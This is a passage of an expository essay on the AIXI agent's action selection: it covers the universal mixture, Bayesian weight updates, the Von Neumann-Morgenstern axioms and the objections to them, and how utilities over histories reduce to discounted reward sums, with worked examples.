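# How AIXI Chooses Actions: Expected Discounted Return, Von Neumann-Morgenstern Rationality and the Separation of Agent from Environment

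## Agents, environments and histories in AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent. Such an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and has to work out which behaviour brings in the most reward over time. AIXI has unlimited computing power and starts by assuming only that its surroundings follow some computable probability law. Nobody can run it, because no algorithm computes its choices exactly. Researchers use it as a reference point for reward maximisation without resource limits.

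AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best course of action when the probabilities of all consequences are known. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction applies when they are unknown. It predicts how a sequence will continue by weighing every program that could have produced it so far, but it does not include actions. In April 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* took the decision-theoretic formula for the best action and replaced the unknown true probabilities with a version of Solomonoff's that allows for actions. Hutter called the result AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for those probabilities, and "AIXI" spells the letter out. His 2005 book gave the theory its full mathematical form. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is the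 current exposition, and adds a gentler account of the prerequisites and the results of the two decades in between.

### The interaction cycle

Time runs in steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment responds with a percept e_t = (o_t, r_t), which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The agent therefore chooses its first action before it has seen anything.

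Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are its motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations are camera and sensor readings, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. Leike notes that the electronics in a robot run at discrete frequencies anyway, so dividing a continuous world into steps is less artificial than it may look.

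Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and environment as two computers joined by two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on the other tape, which the agent then reads. Each computer also has a work tape that the other cannot access, so they exchange only actions and percepts. This is the dualistic model of an agent.

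The history before step t, written h_{<t}, is the full record a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_{t−1} e_{t−1}. The number of possible histories grows quickly with length. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, a single cycle can go eight ways, so there are just over a billion possible histories of ten steps.

A policy and an environment together generate a history. A policy π gives the probability π(a_t | h_{<t}) of each next action a_t after every possible history h_{<t}. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) of each next percept e_t after every history and action. Either is deterministic if it always assigns probability 1 to a single option. A policy must cover every history, including those that will never occur, so it is a complete plan of behaviour.

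When a policy meets an environment, the two together fix the probability of every history. This is the history distribution, and it is a product with one factor for each action and one for each percept:

ν^π(h_{1:t}) = Π_{k=1}^{t} π(a_k | h_{<k}) · ν(e_k | h_{<k} a_k)

A machine with a lamp and two buttons illustrates the formula. At step 1 the lamp shows green or red, with probability 1/2 each. At step 2 it is dark. At step 3 the left button gives a reward of 1 if the lamp was green at step 1, and the right button gives 1 if it was red. All other rewards are 0. In this example, the agent waits during the first two steps, when its actions have no effect, and its policy is to press left with probability 0.8 after seeing green. The history "wait, green, wait, dark, left, reward" then has probability 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

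### Actions as inputs

It is often useful to pull the environment's factors out of this product and leave the policy's behind. The notation for what remains has a double bar:

ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) = Π_{k=1}^{t} ν(e_k | h_{<k} a_k)

This is the probability that the environment produces the percepts e_1 … e_t if it receives the actions a_1 … a_t as inputs. The environment assigns no probability to the actions, so the expression is not an ordinary conditional probability, though it looks like one.

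The lamp machine shows the difference. If an agent presses left exactly when it saw green, an observer who learns that it pressed left can conclude that the lamp was green, so the conditional probability of green given "left" is 1. But the probability that the machine shows green when the inputs are "wait, wait, left" is still 1/2, because the button at step 3 doesn't affect the lamp at step 1. An agent that confused the two quantities would treat its later choice as a way to influence an earlier event. Hutter's original term for these objects contained the word "conditional", and Leike replaced it with "contextual" to keep readers from confusing the two.

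In general, a percept may depend on all actions up to and including the current one, but not on later ones. Hutter defines an environment as taking an entire infinite sequence of actions as input, so he has to impose this condition separately: if two action sequences agree up to step t, the probabilities of the percepts up to step t must be the same for both. Environments that satisfy the condition are called chronological. The product above satisfies it automatically, since the factor for step k contains no action after a_k.

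### Why the context is the whole history

Most work on reinforcement learning makes a stronger assumption. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action:

ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) = ν(e_t | o_{t−1} a_t)

The last observation then contains everything relevant about the past, which is why the literature on MDPs calls it the state.

The lamp machine is not an MDP, because the last observation before step 3 is "dark" whatever the colour was. A policy that looks only at that observation earns at most 1/2 on average, while a policy that uses the history earns 1 every time. If the machine displayed the colour and the step number throughout, the last observation would be enough and the machine would be an MDP. According to Leike, most Atari video games also become MDPs if the four most recent frames count as one observation. This kind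 of change doesn't work for every environment. Leike's example is a trip to the supermarket, where you can't tell from the shelves what is missing at home. An MDP also can't contain a second learner, because what a learner does next depends on more of its past than the latest observation.

AIXI does not assume the Markov property, so it bases each decision on the complete history. One could call the complete history a state, and the Markov property would then hold trivially, but as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out, every such state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. Standard algorithms for MDPs learn by returning to the same state many times, which is impossible here. Even single percepts hardly ever recur at the scale Hutter had in mind, with inputs of around 2^16 bits (2^65536 possible inputs) and a lifetime of about 2^32 cycles.

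If no situation comes up twice, experience can only help by way of beliefs about which environment the agent is in.

### The universal mixture

AIXI's belief is a weighted sum over environments, called the universal mixture:

ξ(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}), with w_ν = 2^{−K(ν)}

The sum runs over all chronological environments that are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate their probabilities from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. These include every computable environment. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and then halts when run on a fixed universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can simulate every other). For an environment ν, K(ν) is the complexity of ν's number in a fixed list of the environments in the sum.

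Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The mixture keeps every hypothesis consistent with the evidence but favours the simpler ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the first principle to Epicurus and the second to William of Ockham. Equivalently, the mixture can be defined without K as the probability that the universal machine's output begins with the percepts in question when its program is a series of random coin flips and its input is the agent's actions. This definition also favours simplicity, because short programs come up more often by chance.

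The weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits, but a change of c bits changes the weight by a factor of 2^c. Leike proved that some choices of machine make AIXI misbehave drastically, although Hutter regarded the dependence as slight. Hutter's description of the theory as "parameter-free" is therefore too generous.

Evidence shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. After a history, the new weight of an environment is its old weight times the probability it gave to the percepts, divided by the probability that the whole mixture gave to them:

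w(ν | h_{<t}) = w_ν · ν(e_{<t} || a_{<t}) / ξ(e_{<t} || a_{<t})

Suppose there are only three possible environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits (real ones would be far larger). Each has a single button that gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The agent presses the button and gets a reward of 1.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of the reward | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
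| The button never pays | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The button always pays | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| The button pays half the time | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

The products add up to 5/16, the probability the mixture gave to the reward, and dividing each product by 5/16 gives the last column. One percept has eliminated the hypothesis that started with the most weight. The mixture's probability for a second reward from the same button is now 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10. If the second press gives no reward, "always pays" is eliminated too, leaving only the random button. A deterministic hypothesis is eliminated by its first wrong prediction, while a stochastic one only gains or loses weight unless it gave probability zero to what happened.

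The weights before the update add up to 7/8, not 1. The full infinite sum can also fall short of 1, and the division corrects for this.

The policy does not appear in the updating formula because the probability that the agent would choose its actions is the same under every hypothesis about the environment, so it cancels. The agent therefore learns about the environment only from the percepts that follow its actions, not from its own choice of actions.

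Simpler environments start with more weight, but evidence can overcome that advantage. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight. Their weights become equal after ten percepts if the more complex environment gave each one probability 1 and the simpler environment gave each one probability 1/2.

For pure prediction, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this kind of learning succeeds whenever the true source μ is computable. For binary sequences, the expected squared error of the mixture's predictions, summed over all time, is at most about 0.35 × K(μ), plus a constant. Because this sum is finite over infinitely many steps, the errors shrink to zero. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* extends the argument to environments that respond to actions, for predictions along the sequence of actions the agent actually takes.

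Some hypotheses in the sum stop making predictions at some point, so the probabilities that ξ assigns to the continuations of a history can add up to less than the probability of the history itself. This makes ξ a semimeasure, not a full probability distribution.

### The rule in words

At each step, AIXI has the history so far and a weight for each environment, updated on that history. For any policy it might follow from then on, the weighted mixture of environments gives a probability for each possible future. The return of a future is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount weight for its time step. The policy's expected return is the probability-weighted average of these returns, and a recursion computes it. AIXI takes the first action of a policy with the highest expected return, breaking ties arbitrarily. When the next percept arrives, AIXI updates the weights and chooses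 again.

AIXI's rule for choosing actions has no separate term for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an action likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty can raise the rewards it expects later, and the expected return already counts those rewards. AIXI therefore explores when it expects the later rewards to make up for any reward it gives up by exploring, and stops otherwise.

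## The Von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and expected utility over histories

AIXI ranks policies by their expected return, which is the average of their possible returns weighted by probability. An agent could instead compare policies by their worst or median return. The usual argument for the average is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Aslanides (2016) cites it in *AIXIJS*, the thesis accompanying a browser demonstration of AIXI and related agents. Aslanides explains that noise in the environment and in the policy makes it impossible to maximise the return directly, so the agent has to maximise it in expectation. According to Aslanides, this follows from the theorem, but only part of it does.

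### Four axioms for preferences between lotteries

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and here the outcomes are histories. Each policy produces a distribution over histories in the environment, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery. The lottery pA + (1−p)B runs lottery A with probability p and lottery B otherwise. A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good.

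Suppose a cleaning robot's day has three possible histories: it cleans the flat, stays on its charger, or falls down the stairs. Its owner prefers them in that order. The axioms are four conditions on how the owner ranks lotteries over these histories.

| Axiom | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) | The owner can compare "charger" with a 95% chance of "clean" and a 5% chance of "fall" |
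| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | "Clean" beats "charger" and "charger" beats "fall", so "clean" beats "fall" |
| Independence | For every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C | "Clean" beats "charger", so an even chance of "clean" or "fall" beats an even chance of "charger" or "fall" |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then some p makes pA + (1−p)C ~ B | "Charger" is exactly as good as a 90% chance of "clean" and a 10% chance of "fall" |

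Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to have no opinion about how they compare. The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement, they can make a series of trades that leaves them with the option they started with and less money.

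Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain independence with a coin that has already landed but is still covered. If it shows heads, you get C whatever you choose. If it shows tails, you get A or B. Your choice matters only if the coin shows tails, so you should choose as if it does.

The axioms cover all lotteries over histories, including ones that no policy could produce in the actual environment. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) take this as the natural way to state a goal. The goal is a preference over histories, and the environment then limits which lotteries are available. This suits AIXI, which needs a goal before it knows which environment it is in.

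### Why the axioms lead to an expectation

The theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each history a number, such that

A ≽ B exactly when Σ_h A(h) u(h) ≥ Σ_h B(h) u(h)

where A(h) is the probability of history h under lottery A. The two sums are the expected utilities of A and B.

The proof builds u from the preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show the construction on four outcomes, but the robot's three also work. The best history, "clean", gets a utility of 1, and the worst, "fall", gets 0. By continuity, some break-even gamble between these two is exactly as good as "charger". In the table, that gamble had a 90% chance of "clean", so "charger" gets a utility of 0.9.

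Now take a lottery with a 30% chance of "clean", 50% of "charger" and 20% of "fall". Independence allows the owner to replace "charger" with its break-even gamble without making the lottery better or worse. What remains is a gamble between "clean" and "fall" alone, in which the chance of "clean" is

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.75

This is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery reduces to such a gamble, and independence implies that a higher chance of the best history is always better, so the owner must rank lotteries by expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof with similar stages. The proof first shows that a mixture becomes more preferred as its better option becomes more likely, then that indifference carries over to mixtures, and then that the break-even points needed for a utility function exist.

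The axioms apply even to a choice that the agent makes only once, so the argument does not depend on repetition. People often justify using averages by appealing to the long run. A casino, for example, can ignore the risk in each spin because it sees so many. AIXI lives through a single history, so its luck cannot even out over many lives.

The version of the Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem that Bowling and colleagues use covers only finite histories, so they add a rule for agents that never stop. Under this rule, one policy is at least as good as another if, for every n from some length onwards, its distribution over n-step histories is at least as good. AIXI instead uses discount weights, which make very late rewards count for very little.

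The utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that if u represents the preferences, then so does u′ = au + b for any a > 0 and any b, and no other function does. This freedom exists because the first step of the construction assigned the values 1 and 0 arbitrarily. If we instead assign 1 to "clean" and −9 to "fall", the utility of "charger" becomes 0, and u′ = 10u − 9. On both scales, the gap between "fall" and "charger" is nine times the gap between "charger" and "clean". Such ratios carry information about the preferences, while the zero point and comparisons between different agents' utility numbers do not.

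Doubling every reward doesn't change any of AIXI's decisions. Neither does adding the same constant to every return, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the square root of every return can change them, because the square root is not an affine function.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that a lottery's probabilities are given, as in roulette, but in most decisions they aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. Even with good weather statistics, she must judge for herself whether they apply that day. AIXI also has to supply its own probabilities. It takes them from the universal mixture ξ, and the theorem gives no reason to believe them. Hutter considers subjective expected utility an incomplete specification of an agent, like Bayesian statistics without a prior.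 He presents AIXI as complete because it specifies the prior, but that choice of prior still has to be justified.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) goes further than Von Neumann and Morgenstern and derives probabilities and utilities together. In Savage's framework, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the agent ranks all such acts. We can then infer its beliefs from its bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine presumably thinks rain more likely. Two of Savage's axioms justify this inference by requiring that the ranking of outcomes not depend on the weather and that the size of the prize not affect which side the person bets on. Another axiom requires that the states can be divided into events so small that none of them matters much to a choice, which allows judgments of "more likely than" to be converted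 into exact probabilities. Savage proved from six axioms that the agent ranks acts by expected utility under a unique probability distribution.

However, the agent must rank a very large set of acts, many of them impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. If the states were AIXI's possible environments and the outcomes were histories, the acts would include one that produces the most rewarding history in every environment, which no policy does.

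Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, take the rewards as given and derive only the probabilities, which fits AIXI better, since its rewards arrive as numbers. They consider contracts of the form (x_1, …, x_m), where the agent receives x_i if the next symbol is i, and a negative x_i is a loss. A rational agent meets four conditions:

- It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
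- It finds a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract, with gains and losses swapped, rejectable.
- It accepts sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts.
- It accepts any contract that cannot lose, and never accepts one that loses whatever happens.

There are therefore unique probabilities p_1, …, p_m, summing to 1, such that the agent accepts a contract if Σ p_i x_i is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative. Geometrically, each contract is a point in m-dimensional space. The acceptable contracts fill the space on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the probabilities determine its tilt. For example, if an agent is indifferent to a contract that pays 1 when a lamp is green and costs 3 when it is red, its probability for green must be 3/4.

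Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to sequences of decisions and then to countable classes of environments. For countable classes, under some further conditions, the rational agent maximises Σ_ν w_ν V_ν^π, the weighted sum of the total reward that policy π would earn in each environment ν. This has the form of AIXI's rule, but the axioms do not determine the weights. An agent that gave complex environments more weight than simple ones could also satisfy the axioms. The axioms therefore support using a mixture but not the particular weights 2^{−K(ν)}, which still rest on the preference for simplicity. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) accordingly treats rationality as only one of the principles behind the theory.

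*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) criticises a later version of these axioms, from 2015, for classing many common algorithms as irrational. These include any learner with ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action that looks best but picks one at random with a small probability ε. The criticism is fair if the aim is to evaluate existing software, but it matters less for AIXI, which explores only when it expects exploration to increase its return.

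### Utility and return

The theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the preferences, but it does not limit what that function rewards. The function could, for example, count how often a lamp shows green. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) treat the return as one choice of utility function among many and trace that choice to the promise of reinforcement learning. They extend AIXI to other utility functions over histories.

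Even an agent that cares only about its return and always prefers more to less doesn't have to maximise the expected return. Suppose it chooses between a certain return of 0.4 and an even chance of 0 or 1. The table gives the expected utility of both options for three utility functions of the return G. The last column gives the certain return that would be as good as the gamble.

| Utility | Certain 0.4 | Even chance of 0 or 1 | Choice | Break-even return |
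|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (AIXI) | 0.4 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0.5 |
| √G | 0.632 | 0.5 | Certain 0.4 | 0.25 |
| G² | 0.16 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0.707 |

All three agents satisfy the four axioms, since each ranks lotteries by the expectation of a utility function. AIXI is the risk-neutral one, so it values every gamble at its expected return and ignores the spread. The agent in the second row is risk-averse and would accept any certain return above 0.25 instead of the gamble. The theorem does not imply that either agent is mistaken.

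*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a shortcut that relies on completeness and transitivity alone. Any complete and transitive ranking of countably many histories has a utility function. Defining the value of a lottery as the expectation of that function then ensures independence and continuity. But many utility functions fit the same ranking of histories. G, √G and G², for example, all put guaranteed returns in the same order but rank the gamble differently. Choosing among them requires preferences between lotteries, which the shortcut leaves out.

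Sunehag and Hutter's axioms do imply risk neutrality, because they assume it. They require every positive multiple of an acceptable contract to be acceptable too. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its return satisfies all of Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but violates this requirement. If its return is 0.5, it accepts an even chance of gaining 0.1 or losing 0.09, which raises its expected utility from 0.7071 to 0.7075. It refuses the same contract at five times the size, which would lower its expected utility to 0.612.

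A defender of AIXI can answer that the rewards are supposed to be utilities already. A designer who is cautious about money can let the rewards grow more slowly than the money, and AIXI will then be cautious about money while remaining risk-neutral about return. Further axioms about how preferences treat time give a utility function the form of a sum of rewards. On this reading the theorem supports maximising the expected return, but only if the rewards were chosen so that their discounted sum is the designer's utility function. It is not enough for the rewards to go up when things go well. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh attach the same condition to expected utility in general, saying that one has to make sure the quantity being maximised is a utility in the theorem's sense.

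### Objections to completeness

The theorem holds in both directions, so any agent that ranks lotteries by an expectation satisfies the four axioms. AIXI therefore satisfies them wherever its probabilities add up to 1. Where they add up to less than 1, Wyeth and Hutter consider treating the missing probability as the chance that the history ends, and also consider using a different kind of average, the Choquet expectation. The objections to the axioms concern whether rationality requires such preferences and whether people's goals have this form.

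The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on completeness with a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. A reasonable person may be unable to say which is better, yet not be indifferent. Someone who was indifferent would prefer the first option if a third person also learned to read, but many people still wouldn't prefer it.

One reply is that people have to choose anyway, and their choices reveal a complete ranking. That works only if a preference is just a disposition to choose, but most philosophers think it is a judgement that explains the choice. Richard Jeffrey suggested a weaker requirement, which most decision theorists now accept. It allows gaps in an agent's preferences if they could be filled without breaking the other axioms. An agent with gaps has a set of utility functions, one for each way of filling them. It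 can discard an option if another does at least as well on every function and better on at least one.

Several options may survive this test, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions. A common tie-breaker picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility, but this ignores every evaluation except the most pessimistic one. AIXI never has this problem, because each action's expected return is a single number. Instead, whoever sets the rewards must decide in advance how many readers are worth one longer life.

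### Objections to independence

The best-known objection to independence comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the version below, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn, and each lottery pays according to the number on that ticket.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
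| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 rules out ending up with nothing, and L3 to L4, because they may well get nothing either way. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so by independence that column should not affect the choice. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. No utility function fits both preferences, because preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 u($2400) to be greater than 0.33 u($2500) + 0.01 u($0), and preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller. An agent whose return is proportional to the prize would choose L1 and L3, each by a margin of $9 in expected winnings.

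The philosopher John Broome replies that the table misdescribes the outcomes. He argues that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2400 is worse than simply winning nothing, and that the conflict disappears once the description includes the regret. This reply is easy to state in terms of histories, because a history records the agent's actions. "Chose L1, won nothing" and "chose L3, won nothing" are therefore different histories, and a utility function can assign them different values. Their returns can differ only if their rewards do.

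The same move could justify almost any pattern of choices, so independence would rule out very little. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2013) keeps the original outcomes and weakens the axiom instead. In Buchak's theory, an agent has a risk function in addition to its probabilities and utilities. The risk function describes how far the agent will trade a chance of something good against a risk of something bad, so the contribution of one outcome can depend on the other possible outcomes.

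An agent that considers only the worst possible return is cautious in a different way from the √G agent, which satisfies independence. The worst-case agent violates that axiom. It prefers a certain return of 0.4 to a certain return of 0.2, but if each is mixed with an even chance of 0, it is indifferent between them because the worst return is 0 in both cases.

### Objections to continuity

The continuity axiom implies that you would accept some sufficiently small probability of death for the chance to gain $10. Many people deny this when asked. The usual reply is that these same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing a street carries a small risk of death.

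The reply shows that people accept such risks in practice, but not that a coherent agent has to. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that, without the continuity axiom, an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence still maximises an expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers rather than a single number. The agent compares these lists lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal.

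Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply this result to sequential decisions, with AI safety as a motive. They introduce a "Safety First" axiom, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. This contradicts continuity, which requires some mixture of a good safe lottery and the disaster to be exactly as good as a mediocre safe lottery. Under Safety First no such mixture exists, because the mixture is worse than the mediocre lottery if the disaster has any probability at all and better if it has none. In their example, an agent plans four steps ahead, and some moves carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting point it gives up a high reward for a safer route. From another, where both routes are equally safe, it goes for the reward. The agent has to track both the probability of staying safe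 and the expected reward.

AIXI cannot have such preferences. Its return is never below 0, so no history is infinitely bad. It would exchange a certain return of 0.5 for a 99% chance of 0.51 and a 1% chance of 0, because the gamble's expected return is 0.5049. An agent also does not need continuity to act. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agent is looking for the best action and does not need break-even probabilities.

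Strict priority also has a drawback. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson argued in 2024 that lexicographic theories are hypersensitive to trivial differences in value, and defenders of the approach replied in 2025. The problem would be serious for an agent with AIXI's beliefs. The universal mixture includes every computable environment, so every available action would carry some probability of disaster, and two actions would hardly ever carry exactly the same probability. The agent would therefore choose whichever action minimised that probability, even if the difference was only one in a trillion, and expected reward would almost never affect its choice.

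## From a utility over histories to a discounted sum of rewards

The Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives each history a single number but doesn't divide it among the steps, so the robot's owner can't use it to work out how much the third hour of cleaning was worth. AIXI's return, Σ γ_t r_t, has one term for each step, and the designer chooses the weights γ_t in advance. A utility function takes this form only if the owner's preferences also treat time in a particular way.

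### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the hypothesis started as a way to organise thinking about goals, but that researchers often take it for granted.

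Bowling and colleagues stated the hypothesis precisely enough to prove or refute it. It holds for a given preference over histories if some reward function and discounting rule together rank all policies in the same order as the preference does. Whether it holds depends on which inputs the reward function can use.

### Rewards as changes in utility

If a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the four axioms are enough. Let h be a history and x the next step, meaning an action and the percept that follows it. The reward for x is the utility it adds:

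r(x; h) = u(h·x) − u(h)

where h·x is the history h followed by x. When we add up these rewards, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

Σ_{k=1}^{n} [u(h_{1:k}) − u(h_{<k})] = u(h_{1:n}) − u(ε)

Here ε is the empty history. Its utility is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected total reward also has the highest expected utility.

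Suppose the robot's owner assigns a utility of 1 to a day with a clean kitchen and a clean bedroom, 0.3 to a day with one clean room, and 0 to a day with none. A robot that cleans the kitchen first earns 0.3 for the kitchen and 0.7 for the bedroom. If it cleans the bedroom first, it earns 0.7 for the kitchen. The total is 1 either way, but the reward for cleaning the kitchen depends on what the robot did earlier. A fixed reward for each room wouldn't work, because it would have to be 0.3 to match the utility of one clean room, and two clean rooms would then earn only 0.6.

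Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent generally can't work out such a reward from its latest observation, and that a limited agent or observer may not have enough memory to compute it at all. They therefore look for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. AIXI, however, reads its reward r_t from the percept rather than computing it, and the percept may depend on the whole history. A supervisor who remembers earlier events can therefore reward AIXI for changes in utility.

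The construction also needs a utility for unfinished histories. The essay *utility versus reward function partial equivalence* uses the expected utility if the agent followed some fixed default policy from then on. If the task has a known last step, any default policy will do, because no actions remain after that step. In an endless task, the choice of default can matter. In the essay's counterexample, the utility is 1 if the agent chooses action a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. If the default policy is to choose b, every unfinished history has an expected utility of 0, so all rewards are 0 and the agent has no reason to choose a. Making a the default fixes this example, since the first b then brings a loss of 1. But AIXI also discounts its rewards, which makes late losses hard to express.

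### Bounded rewards and fixed weights

AIXI multiplies the reward of step t by γ_t, so the supervisor has to divide by γ_t first:

r_t = [u(h_{1:t}) − u(h_{<t})] / γ_t

With γ_t = 2^{−t}, changing utility by 1 requires a reward of 2 at step 1, 1,024 at step 10 and more than a million at step 20. AIXI's rewards cannot keep growing like this. *Universal agents and utility functions* explains that they are part of the percept, and the set of possible percepts is finite, so there is a largest reward.

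Rescaling solves the problem for tasks of limited length. Suppose there is a constant C such that step t never changes the utility by more than Cγ_t in either direction. Then the rewards

r_t = 1/2 + [u(h_{1:t}) − u(h_{<t})] / (2Cγ_t)

all lie between 0 and 1, and the return equals u/(2C) plus a constant. If the task ends at step 10 and no step changes the utility by more than 1, C = 1,024 is large enough.

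In an endless task there may be no such constant. Suppose a good step at time t adds 1/t² to the utility. The total stays below 1.65, but the contributions shrink much more slowly than 2^{−t}.

| Step | Utility added | Weight γ_t | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 1/1,024 | 10.24 |
| 20 | 1/400 | about 1 in a million | about 2,600 |
| 30 | 1/900 | about 1 in a billion | about 1.2 million |

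The last column grows without limit, so no rescaling brings every reward into range. The partial-equivalence essay uses the same 1/t² pattern to show that a bounded utility can need unbounded rewards at any constant discount rate. A designer who knows the goal in advance could make γ_t proportional to 1/t², since AIXI accepts any weights with a finite sum. But for any such weights, there is another utility that fades more slowly than they do.

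No discounted sum of bounded rewards with fixed weights can reproduce the utility that rewards choosing a for ever. If two histories agree for the first n steps, their returns can differ by at most Γ_{n+1}, the remaining discount weight, which shrinks to zero as n grows. But the first b lowers this utility by 1, no matter how late it comes.

### Indifference about which prospect to delay

To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write x·A for the lottery A with the step x placed in front of it, and let γ(x) be a number between 0 and 1 for each possible step x. The axiom requires that, for all lotteries A and B and every step x,

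1/(1+γ(x)) (x·A) + γ(x)/(1+γ(x)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(x)) (x·B) + γ(x)/(1+γ(x)) A

This is easiest to understand when γ(x) = 1, which makes all the probabilities 1/2. Let x be an hour on the charger, A a day of cleaning and B a day of standing idle. Both sides then give an even chance of A or B, and an even chance that the robot spends the hour on the charger first. They differ only in whether that hour delays A or B. The axiom requires the owner to be indifferent between the two sides, even if A is far better than B.

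For other values of γ(x), it helps to write the axiom in terms of utilities:

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x) [u(A) − u(B)]

Delaying two prospects by the same step shrinks the gap in utility between them by the factor γ(x), whatever the prospects are. If γ(x) = 1/2, a gap of 1 becomes 1/2.

The reward form follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and define r(x) as the utility of the single step x. The equation becomes

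u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x) u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has a utility of this form if and only if it satisfies the four Von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference. Applied repeatedly, the formula gives

u(x_1 x_2 x_3) = r(x_1) + γ(x_1) r(x_2) + γ(x_1) γ(x_2) r(x_3)

The preferences determine the discount. If one hour of cleaning has a utility of 1 and two hours have a utility of 1.5, the second hour counts half as much as the first, so γ(x) = 1/2. If γ(x) = 0, nothing that happens after x matters, as at the end of a game.

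If γ(x) is the same number γ for every step, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on. AIXI also allows weights without a constant ratio, such as 1/t², which the theorem doesn't cover in general. Adding a step at the start delays every later reward by one step, which reduces the first reward's weight to 1/4 of its previous value but the second's to 4/9, so the weights don't all shrink by the same factor. The theorem does cover these weights if every observation includes the time, because γ(x) can then depend on it.

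### Memoryless preferences and the plain sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a condition that is easier to judge. Their memorylessness axiom requires that, for every beginning τ and all lotteries L and M that could follow it,

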